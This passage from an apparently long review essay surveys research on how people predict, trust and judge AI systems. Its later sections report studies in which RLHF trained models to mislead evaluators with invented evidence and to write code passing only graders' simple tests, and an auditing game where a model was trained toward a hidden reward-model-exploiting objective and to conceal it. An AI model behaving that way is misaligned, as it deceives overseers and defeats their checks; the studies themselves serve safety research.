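These generalizations can make a more capable model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model correctly concludes that it is good only for arithmetic, so she gives it only arithmetic and it gets everything right. The second model impresses her, so she gives it all three kinds of problem. If she gives it equal numbers of each, a third of its answers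 are wrong. She also gets twice as many right answers as before, so whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

To compare real models, the researchers scored the beliefs people would have after seeing one of a model's answers. Let $y$ be 1 if the model gets the next question right and 0 if it does not, and let $b$ be the person's belief that it will. Each pair of questions then contributes

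$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

and the researchers rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to distrust a right one. A value of 1 suits someone who uses the model whenever she thinks it more likely to be right than wrong, and a value of 99 suits someone who uses it only when she is at least 99% sure.

When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models (0.57) and Alpaca, one of the smallest, scored lowest (0.47). When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca highest (0.392). Vafa and colleagues attribute this to people becoming too optimistic about what else a large model can do after a short interaction with it.

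The reversal is small. With a weight of 99, the score is almost entirely one minus the average belief on questions the model fails. The scores imply that people would give both models a little over a 60% chance on those questions, with a difference of only a point or two between the models. The researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs, which may be too few to establish such a small difference. With average beliefs near 60%, a user who insisted on 99% certainty would rarely use either model on those questions. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates, not answers people gave, and no respondent had to decide whether to use a model. The arithmetic example shows that a stronger model can do worse on the questions people choose for it, but the evidence that GPT-4 did so is weak.

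### Human difficulty as a guide

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a simple rule behind such generalizations, which they call human projection. People imagine that a model has some level of ability and each question some level of difficulty, and they assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for the model. So they take failure on an easy question as strong evidence of low ability, and success on a hard one as strong evidence of high ability. In the money games of the previous section, people projected human preferences rather than human difficulty.

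The researchers took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how many people failed each one. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, but its failures had no detectable relation to how hard people found the problems. Participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on a problem. For each 10-point rise in the percentage of people who failed the problem, participants lowered their prediction for a person by 6.5 points and their prediction for ChatGPT by 3.2 points. They would have predicted ChatGPT's performance best by ignoring how hard people found the problem.

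Participants revised their predictions for the first problem after seeing how ChatGPT or the person did on a second one. As the rule implies, a failure lowered their expectations more when the second problem was easy for people, and a success raised them more when it was hard.

Projection makes it difficult to use a model for only some tasks, because people who believe in a single scale of ability expect whoever does better on one task to do better on all of them. To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 participants 60 problems to assign one at a time to a person or to an AI. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. Participants saw the result of each choice, then committed to a person or the AI for ten more problems of each kind.

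The best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which gives an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using the AI for everything. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants used it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". With the humanlike presentation, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% with the black box. The groups had fewer than 60 people each, and the researchers picked success rates that would tempt people to overuse the AI. Still, after 60 rounds of feedback, a substantial minority had either not noticed that the AI did equally well on easy and hard problems or not acted on it.

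Projection can also put people off a good system. Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, sometimes misreads them. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install it, or a recommendation for baby food. Both answers are useless to her, but the first is a mistake a person might plausibly make. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real errors that were either plausible or implausible for a person. The implausible errors lowered expectations of the chatbot by 80% more than the plausible ones did. Of the parents who saw implausible errors, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot instead of to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw plausible ones. Parents rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so an implausible error was a poor reason to stop using it.

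In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that how hard people find a question is quite a good guide to whether a model will get it wrong. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting text. They rated each item's difficulty by the percentage of people expected to fail it. In nearly every case, the models made more errors as items became harder for people.

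The two results are compatible because the sums in Zhou and colleagues' test ranged from one digit to a hundred, while school mathematics problems vary much less in difficulty. Over such a wide range, nearly anything that makes a sum harder for a person will also make it harder for a language model. Projection is therefore a reasonable first guess about an unfamiliar model, but people make mistakes when they treat it as precise.

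People's predictions are particularly inaccurate for easy questions. A user who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers will assume that it can add 3913 and 92, but sometimes it cannot. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and still failed some very simple ones. No LLaMA model answered 60% of even the easiest questions correctly. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

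Newer models also gave users less warning that an answer might be wrong. Early models often produced no usable answer when a question was too hard for them. Later models, which developers trained to follow instructions and please users, gave plausible wrong answers instead. Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the answers and found a safe region, where the model rarely erred and people caught most of its errors, only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are easy to check by comparing the letters.

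All these findings concern models from 2020 to 2023, and evidence about specific failures becomes outdated quickly. Zhou and colleagues excluded models that use external tools or reason at length, and a model that uses a calculator should add 3913 and 92 correctly every time. The way people infer what a model can do may change more slowly. Participants in the two 2026 delegation experiments described earlier still misjudged how accurate an AI was.

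### Forecasting GPT-4 with a probability attached

Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, asks visitors to a website to state the probability that GPT-4, as OpenAI first released it, will answer each of 28 questions correctly. The questions include finding the best move in chess, writing code to draw a flag and solving a crossword clue. The game uses log-loss, which is

$$-\ln(\text{probability given to what actually happened})$$

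A lower loss is better. A forecast of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 whatever happens. The highest loss in the game is 6.9, for being almost certain and wrong, with a probability of 0.1% on the true outcome.

In the results Carlini displayed in July 2026, the average player did worse than someone who left the slider at 50% on every question. The mean loss over all questions was 1.40, compared with 0.69 for always leaving the slider at 50%. The average loss was above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions, all except the capital of France and an integration problem.

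Players could have predicted GPT-4 correctly quite often and still had this average loss, because log-loss heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. For example, a player who enters 99.9% for whatever she expects to happen and is right on 80% of the questions would have an average loss of 1.38, about the same as the real average. Her Brier score would be 0.20, better than the 0.25 she would get for always saying 50%. The real average is still evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster cannot average more than 0.69 in the long run.

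It is less clear how far this applies beyond the game. Carlini invites visitors to send him questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses. If he chose his own questions the same way, someone who was well calibrated about ordinary questions could do badly on these. The players were volunteers, and some may have entered numbers carelessly. Even the question about the capital of France had an average loss of 0.12, which fewer than 2% of players could have produced by entering a probability of zero.

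### Judging an answer after reading it

Carlini's players had to forecast without seeing GPT-4's answer, but users more often see the answer and must decide whether to believe it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* tested how well people do this, with 301 participants and three models (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini).

Participants judged each answer from the model's explanation, without seeing the probability the model assigned to it. Mark Steyvers, who led the work, described two gaps between people's confidence and the model's (UC Irvine, 2025). The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

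The models' own probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers much better than the participants' estimates did. The models' probabilities had an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates had one of 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the answers themselves, and the explanations gave them little help in judging whether the answers were correct.

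The calibration gap is harder to interpret because the researchers picked questions so that the model's confidence was spread roughly evenly from low to high. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of these questions, so anyone with a realistic idea of how often chatbots are right on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions cannot explain poor discrimination in the same way, because a general belief that chatbots are usually right doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

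In a second set of experiments, the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants gave much lower estimates when the model wrote that it was not sure. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra length did not help them pick out the correct answers. The area under the ROC curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was.

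Since people respond to such wording, it could in principle show them how much to trust a model. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those trials, both gaps narrowed, but participants' own answers did not improve. Recognizing that a model is probably wrong is of limited use to people who don't know the right answer. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

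People who use a model to check factual claims can also be confident when they are wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that participants with such help averaged more than 60% confidence both when their judgements were right and when they were wrong. They were less confident with explanations than with retrieved text, whether they were right or wrong.

### How confident the machine seems

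When a chatbot's answer doesn't include how confident it is, people have to infer this from other cues. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on which cues they use. In the first, participants watched another agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated the agent's confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers described the agent as another participant half the time and as a robot the other half. The same rules generated both agents' choices and response times.

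Participants gave higher ratings to quick choices than to slow ones, and to correct choices than to wrong ones (55 versus 45). When the pattern was easier to see, they rated the agent's correct choices higher and its wrong choices slightly lower. People's confidence in their own choices varies in much the same way, so these cues are sensible for judging a person. They may mislead when judging a chatbot, which can be slow simply because its servers are busy.

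Participants also gave the machine more credit for identical behaviour, except when the task was to read emotions.

| Task | Description of the machine | Confidence attributed to the machine | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, with human response times | Robot | 54 | 46 |
| Finding a pattern, with fast and regular responses | Robot | 64 | 52 |
| Finding a pattern, with fast and regular responses | Computer algorithm | 57 | 48 |
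| Comparing the populations of two countries | Computer algorithm | 63 | 59 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | 70 | 70 |

In another experiment, participants found the pattern themselves and then received advice. They switched in about 30% of the cases where the advice contradicted them, and more often when it came from the algorithm than from the person, although both advisers were equally accurate.

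The likely reason is that people expect machines to be good at some tasks. To test this, Colombatto and Fleming showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then made the two equally accurate without telling the participants, who still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident (59 versus 55).

Colombatto and Fleming call the extra confidence that people attribute to AI an illusion. The term is somewhat harsh, because people can reasonably expect an algorithm with a better record to be more confident. The experiments show that people interpret the same behaviour differently depending on who they think produced it, but not which interpretation is more accurate. In the pattern task, the difference shrank as participants watched the robot make more choices. None of the agents was a chatbot that could explain itself, so the experiments are probably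 better evidence of what people expect before they read an answer than of how they judge one.

### Training on approval

People's trust in long, confident answers affects models, because developers train them on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this training rewards the model for producing them.

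Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to mislead people without anybody intending it. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the reading model, they tried two sources of ratings: general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and judgements of answers to the same kind of question. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then judged the reading answers, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs. The evaluators didn't know which answers came from before the training and which from after.

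| Training | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the second row, the evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of questions with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments.

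In a pilot study for the programming task, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed harder ones, and its code became less readable.

This is strong evidence that training on approval can teach a model to give answers that look right, but weaker evidence about how often that happens in practice. The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even then, and the programming result depends on a reward that the researchers designed to be as easy to satisfy as a hurried evaluator. Evaluators also had only three minutes for a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, which few people could read in that time. They had to rely on the model's argument, as a busy user might, and a reader with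 more time would presumably catch more of the errors.

Evaluators also became more confident in their wrong verdicts after the training, although the payment scheme for judging programs makes their stated confidence hard to interpret. A correct verdict at 100% confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1, while a correct verdict at 75% earned $4 and a wrong one $2. Saying they were unsure earned $2. An evaluator who had no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and only $2 by admitting they were unsure. Brier designed his score to remove this incentive to overstate confidence. The scheme may have raised stated confidence throughout, but it was the same for programs written before and after the training, so it doesn't explain why confidence in wrong verdicts rose.

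## Predicting a system after watching it or reading its explanations

Most of the participants described so far had never seen the system do the task before predicting how it would behave. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), 119 university students in Switzerland watched part of each attempt before predicting whether it would succeed. The task was to land a spacecraft between two flags in a video game. The students first played 30 rounds themselves and landed successfully about one time in ten. They then watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by an AI and 20 by a human pilot, each stopped 50% to 75% of the way through. The researchers chose the recordings so that both pilots succeeded 60% of the time.

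The AI was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means it played many games and adjusted towards whatever earned a reward. It tended to land outside the flags and slide along the ground until it was between them, whereas people usually try to steady the craft above the landing pad and then descend.

Some of the students knew which pilot they were watching and the others did not. The table shows how often they predicted correctly.

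| Landing | AI pilot | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, pilot named | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed, pilot named | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful, pilot not named | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed, pilot not named | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Overall, the students were right about 59% of the time for the AI and 68% for the human. Always guessing "success" would have been right 60% of the time, so their skill relative to that baseline was about zero for the AI and 0.2 for the human. But a supervisor needs to catch failures, and always guessing "success" would miss all of them. The students who knew they were watching the AI correctly predicted 54% of its failures, though they also predicted failure in 38% of the landings that succeeded.

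The students found the AI harder to predict than the human, whether or not they knew it was an AI, so the difference probably came from how it flew rather than from their beliefs about machines. But the experiment used only one trained AI, and another that descended straight onto the pad might have been as easy to predict as the human.

Afterwards, the students estimated how many of their 20 predictions for each pilot were right, and earned extra money if they were within one. Their average estimate was about 60% for both pilots, which was almost exactly right for the AI but too low for the human. They did not realize that they were worse at predicting the AI. Students who had played better expected to predict better, by about two percentage points for every ten points on their own landing rate, but their predictions were no more accurate. Being good at a task may make people too confident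 about predicting others who do it, including machines that do it differently.

### Working out what an agent is after

The students knew that both pilots were trying to land. Inferring an unknown goal is harder, because several goals can fit the same behaviour. Experimenters usually make the task manageable by offering a short list of possible goals. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), 120 Americans watched a human and a robot work together to reach one of four coloured gems. For example, the robot might fetch a blue key and unlock a blue door, and then the human would walk towards the blue gem. As the scene unfolded, participants judged which gem the team was trying to reach. Their bonus depended on their Brier score relative to a baseline, which gave them a reason to state their real confidence and lets researchers check its calibration.

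Confidence ratings on a verbal scale are less useful than percentages. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people watched selected clips of game-playing agents, rated how well each one played and whether it needed help, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Researchers can use such ratings to see whether people are more confident when they are right, but not whether they are overconfident, because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to a specific probability of being right.

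Experiments can also make the task easier than it would be in practice. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people with no expertise in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes, then watched one full game by a normal agent and one by a flawed agent, without knowing which was which. They then evaluated 20 screenshots, ten from each agent. The researchers had told them that one agent was flawed and that its sensors were malfunctioning. Someone inspecting a real system would not know whether it had a flaw or what kind.

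### Predict, read an explanation, predict again

Language models can explain their answers in words, which should make them easier to predict than an agent that only moves. Researchers test this by measuring simulatability, or how well a person can predict a system's output on new inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. The predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a new, related question (a "counterfactual"), and predicts the model's answer to the new question.
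2. The predictor then reads the model's explanation of its original answer and predicts again.
3. The researchers put the new question to the model and compare both predictions with its answer.

An explanation is useful to the extent that people predict the model more accurately after reading it than before. It does not have to convince them that the model is right, because they can predict what the model will do from a clear account of the rule it follows, even if the rule is bad.

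*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used tests of this kind with older systems that classified text and tables of data. Few of the explanation methods clearly helped people predict the system, and people's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones had helped. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to language models. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can too. The study found that explanations often led to wrong predictions like this, and that more plausible explanations were not more reliable.

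In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers. Reading its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700.

The improvement for people was small and uneven, although the paper's abstract describes it as consistent. On new questions written by language models, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. On questions that the researchers made by altering the original in set ways, such as rewording it or adding context, accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points. The volunteers always predicted without the explanation first, so part of the rise in their confidence may have come from considering the same question twice. A comparison group that reconsidered without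 reading anything would have shown how much.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest why their confidence rose so much more than their accuracy. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's next answer. Such details sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction. An explanation makes the first answer seem to follow from a rule, and people can easily feel sure about applying that rule to the next question without asking whether the model applies it too.

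Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model used on the new question. After reading that some American schools give free lunches to eligible students, a volunteer could predict GPT-4's answer to whether every student is guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped little when the new question was nearly the same as the old one, because people already expected the same answer. They also failed when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. One volunteer had read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and could not tell what GPT-4 would answer once the conditions changed.

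### When the predictor is another model

Recruiting people is slow, so many researchers now have language models make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to test explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A typical question described a patient and asked whether he had heart disease. Five other models then predicted the tested model's answer about another patient, who differed in at most two respects, such as age and cholesterol. They made this prediction with and without the tested model's explanation of its first answer.

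Mayne and colleagues took the new questions from real data partly because questions in earlier tests could depend on information missing from the explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation of why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compares their weights, and the new question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which is not in the explanation.

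They measured the benefit as the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed. This is the skill formula from the first section, with predictions made without an explanation as the baseline. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 30% of the errors.

Explanations from all 18 models raised predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 points, removing 11% to 37% of the errors. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

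The explanations removed only 6% of the errors on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to predict a model's preferences, because of all the questions in the test, the dilemmas came closest to measuring what a model would choose.

Much of the benefit also did not depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, it still removed 28% to 33% of the errors, compared with 30% to 36% for the model's own explanation. They take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider lacks. The difference is small, though, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from any sensible account of why someone might give that answer.

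Explanations of less orderly behaviour have proved less useful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, using predictors as capable as Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help the predictors. After further training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained specific claims about what would change the behaviour that were often wrong. People usually want an explanation because a model has done something odd, so this result may be more relevant in practice than the gains on medical records.

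It is unclear how far these results apply to people. Hong and Roth had a language model make the same yes-or-no predictions as their volunteers, and the model and the volunteers agreed only about 60% of the time. A model may pick up patterns in an explanation that people miss, or be misled by different things.

### Reading the reasoning itself

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer. Readers may take these steps as a record of how the model reached its conclusion, and so as a better basis for prediction than an explanation written afterwards. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps influence later ones.

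Researchers took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for simple school mathematics problems. They deleted one sentence at a time, had the model continue from the shortened text, and recorded whether its next sentence changed in meaning. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each, choosing which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Answers that at least half of the participants agreed on were right 40% of the time.

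In one problem, a man runs several 60-metre sprints a week, and the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters". The earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" mattered here, because without it the model began its next sentence differently. Most readers would instead trace the model's statement to the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint.

This shows that people misjudge how the parts of such text depend on each other, but not that they would mispredict the model's answers. Deleting a filler phrase can change what a model writes next without changing its answer, and the models solved all of these problems correctly. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

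Participants who expected to do well did no better than the others. However, most scores were so close to chance that luck could account for up to about half of the variation between people. Participants therefore differed little in real ability, which left little for their confidence to reflect.

Other experiments test whether reading an AI system's reasoning helps people decide if its answer is correct. They show how reasoning affects people's trust, though judging an answer is not the same as predicting one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

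| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

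In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they judged answers correctly as often as people who read arguments on both sides. So for the full reasoning, the results do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since that raised acceptance of wrong answers as well. With only about 200 judgements per group, many of these differences could be due to chance.

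People rated the one-sided argument most helpful, although it did not produce the most accurate judgements. This agrees with what Hase and Bansal found for older systems. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. They apparently called reasoning helpful when it had convinced them, and they judged more accurately when unconvinced because half of the answers were wrong.

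An AI's reasoning can persuade people even when they have good reason to doubt it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that an AI lacked crucial information about personality fit. They agreed with it in 77.3% of cases when they saw only its recommendation, and in about 81.5% when they also saw its reasoning. Brief and extensive reasoning had about the same effect, whereas in the previous section, longer explanations made people more confident. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that when reasoning contained errors, people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. People who judge reasoning this way will learn little from it about when the model will make mistakes.

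### What labellers believe about the system they are training

People's beliefs about a system can also affect its training. Developers who use RLHF train a system on the preferences of human labellers, and Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that these preferences depend partly on how capable the labellers think the system is.

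Suppose a labeller compares two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short road along the edge of a cliff and one on a long detour. A labeller who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road. If the trained car steers less precisely than she assumed, training it on her preference will teach it to take a road it may fall off.

In their model, the probability that a labeller prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

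$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\alpha V_1}}{e^{\alpha V_1} + e^{\alpha V_2}}$$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ measure how good the actions in each clip are, assuming the car then drives as the labeller expects. The number $\alpha$ sets how consistently she picks the better clip. If she changes her mind about the car's ability, $V_1$ and $V_2$ change, even though the clips stay the same.

The researchers tested the consequences with simulated labellers and an agent that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the labellers could be wrong about how often. When it never moved at random, it scored an average of 7.9 after training with labellers who knew this, compared with 1.7 to 3.5 with labellers who were wrong. When it made random moves at a rate of 50%, it scored −7.4 if the labellers knew the rate and −8.5 if they thought it made none. But at a rate of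 10%, it scored lower when labellers knew the true rate (1.5) than when they thought it made no random moves (3.1).

To test whether real labellers behave this way, Dandekar and colleagues showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one faster and one more cautious drive. People who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for the cautious clips than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the no-video group.

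The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The analysis included only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. The videos may have changed which answers people felt sure of, in which case the groups were no longer comparable. Watching a crash may also make people value caution more, whatever they think of the car. People wrote less favourable comments about the car's driving after the crash video, which fits the researchers' explanation but does not rule out a change in how much people valued caution.

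Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about a system's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. They did not test whether either would make labellers' beliefs more accurate. The lunar lander results give some reason to doubt that showing behaviour would help, since those students watched most of each landing and still predicted the AI no better than someone who always guessed "success".

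## Finding a hidden objective in a trained model

Most people in the experiments so far spent minutes on each prediction and saw only what a system did or wrote. Professional investigators may have days, and some can also search a model's training data or examine its internal activity.

Auditing games test how much this helps. One group trains a model to have a particular objective and keeps that objective secret. Investigators who know nothing about the training then carry out an alignment audit, a systematic investigation into whether a model has objectives its developers do not want. Because the first group knows the objective, it can check the investigators' conclusions.

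### Four teams, one model

Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran such a game in 2025. They used the model from the first section, which had learned of 52 invented flaws in chatbot scoring. Its exact objective was to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the models in RLHF that learn to predict people's ratings.

One of the flaws is that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, so the model put chocolate in a sushi recipe. It also gave the populations of countries and the atomic numbers of elements for no apparent reason, and recommended similar films whenever a film came up. Each habit looks like a harmless quirk, and they are connected only by the model's belief that reward models reward them. The researchers also trained the model not to disclose its objective.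 After this last stage of training, the share of its answers that mentioned flaws in reward models fell from 39% to 3% on questions designed to draw the objective out.

The plan gave the investigators about a day to look for anything concerning, then about two days to study one odd habit of the model's, adding verses about the poem itself to the end of a poem. They had to explain the habit and list every other behaviour with the same cause. Marks and colleagues counted a report as correct if it traced the habit to the 52 supposed flaws in reward models and identified more than 90% of them. A team could hardly have reached 90% by watching the model, since some of the flaws concern only answers in Korean or programs in Perl. A team that knew the cause could instead ask the model what it had learned about reward models.

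Four teams took part. The times in the table run until a team discovered that the model had learned about these flaws, after which the remaining work was easy. Elapsed hours are those when at least one team member was working, and researcher-hours are the total hours worked by all members.

| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours | Objective found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
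| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Questions to the model only | 14 or more | 70 or more | No |

A sparse autoencoder breaks down the activity inside a model into units called features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. About one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the training data discussed the invented flaws. All three teams that solved the game did so by finding some of these texts.

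Working alone, one researcher on Team 1 found the hidden objective in 90 minutes. He gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and checked which features activated. After examining nearly 200 features, he found one that responded to text about flawed reward models, and the training documents associated with it revealed the objective. Most of his teammates in California were still asleep, so the organizers split the team and let the others continue as Team 2.

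Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its quirks. It found a feature that became active when the model abruptly changed the subject to display one of them. The team examined similar features and found fragments of training text that the organizers had meant to remove, which helped it find more quirks. When it then gave the model a list of the quirks, a feature for flaws in reward models became active.

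Team 3 wrote the first words of an answer and let the model continue, repeating this hundreds of times. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, the invented source of the flaws. The team planned to search the training data for these terms, but first it searched for Carlos Mendoza, a name it had noticed elsewhere in the data, and found the relevant documents. This search succeeded by luck, because the language model that wrote the documents tended to reuse the same few names. The team's next search would have found the documents anyway.

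Team 4 came close to finding the hidden objective. When it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.5, but the team did not connect this to reward models. It identified less than 15% of the model's habits, at most seven of the 52, and never found their cause.

The teams also followed several false leads, each of which fitted the behaviour they had seen. Two teams noticed that the model treated the year as 2025 and spent time on this, but it was only a side effect of the invented documents. Some searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and populations. Team 4 could not rule out that somebody had simply trained the model to show each quirk, though the training data would largely have disproved this.

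The teams submitted an explanation and a list, and their confidence did not affect their grade, so the game measured their accuracy but not their calibration. If each team had given a probability for its best explanation every evening, the results would also show whether Team 4 knew it hadn't found the answer or believed a wrong one.

### What made the difference

Marks and colleagues say that access to the training data was crucial. The best evidence for this is Team 3, which was allowed to examine the model's internals but only questioned the model and searched the data. However, Team 4 is an imperfect comparison because its members came from outside Anthropic and had one day for the second part instead of two. Full access was also not always enough. Before the game, a researcher with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 investigated a prototype of the model for nine hours and failed to find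 its objective.

Team 1 also may not have needed to look inside the model. After the game, Marks and colleagues used a small separate model to rank the training texts by how close they were in meaning to the sentence Team 1 had used. One of the incriminating documents ranked 20th, so anyone with the data and a decent search tool could have found it without access to the model under investigation.

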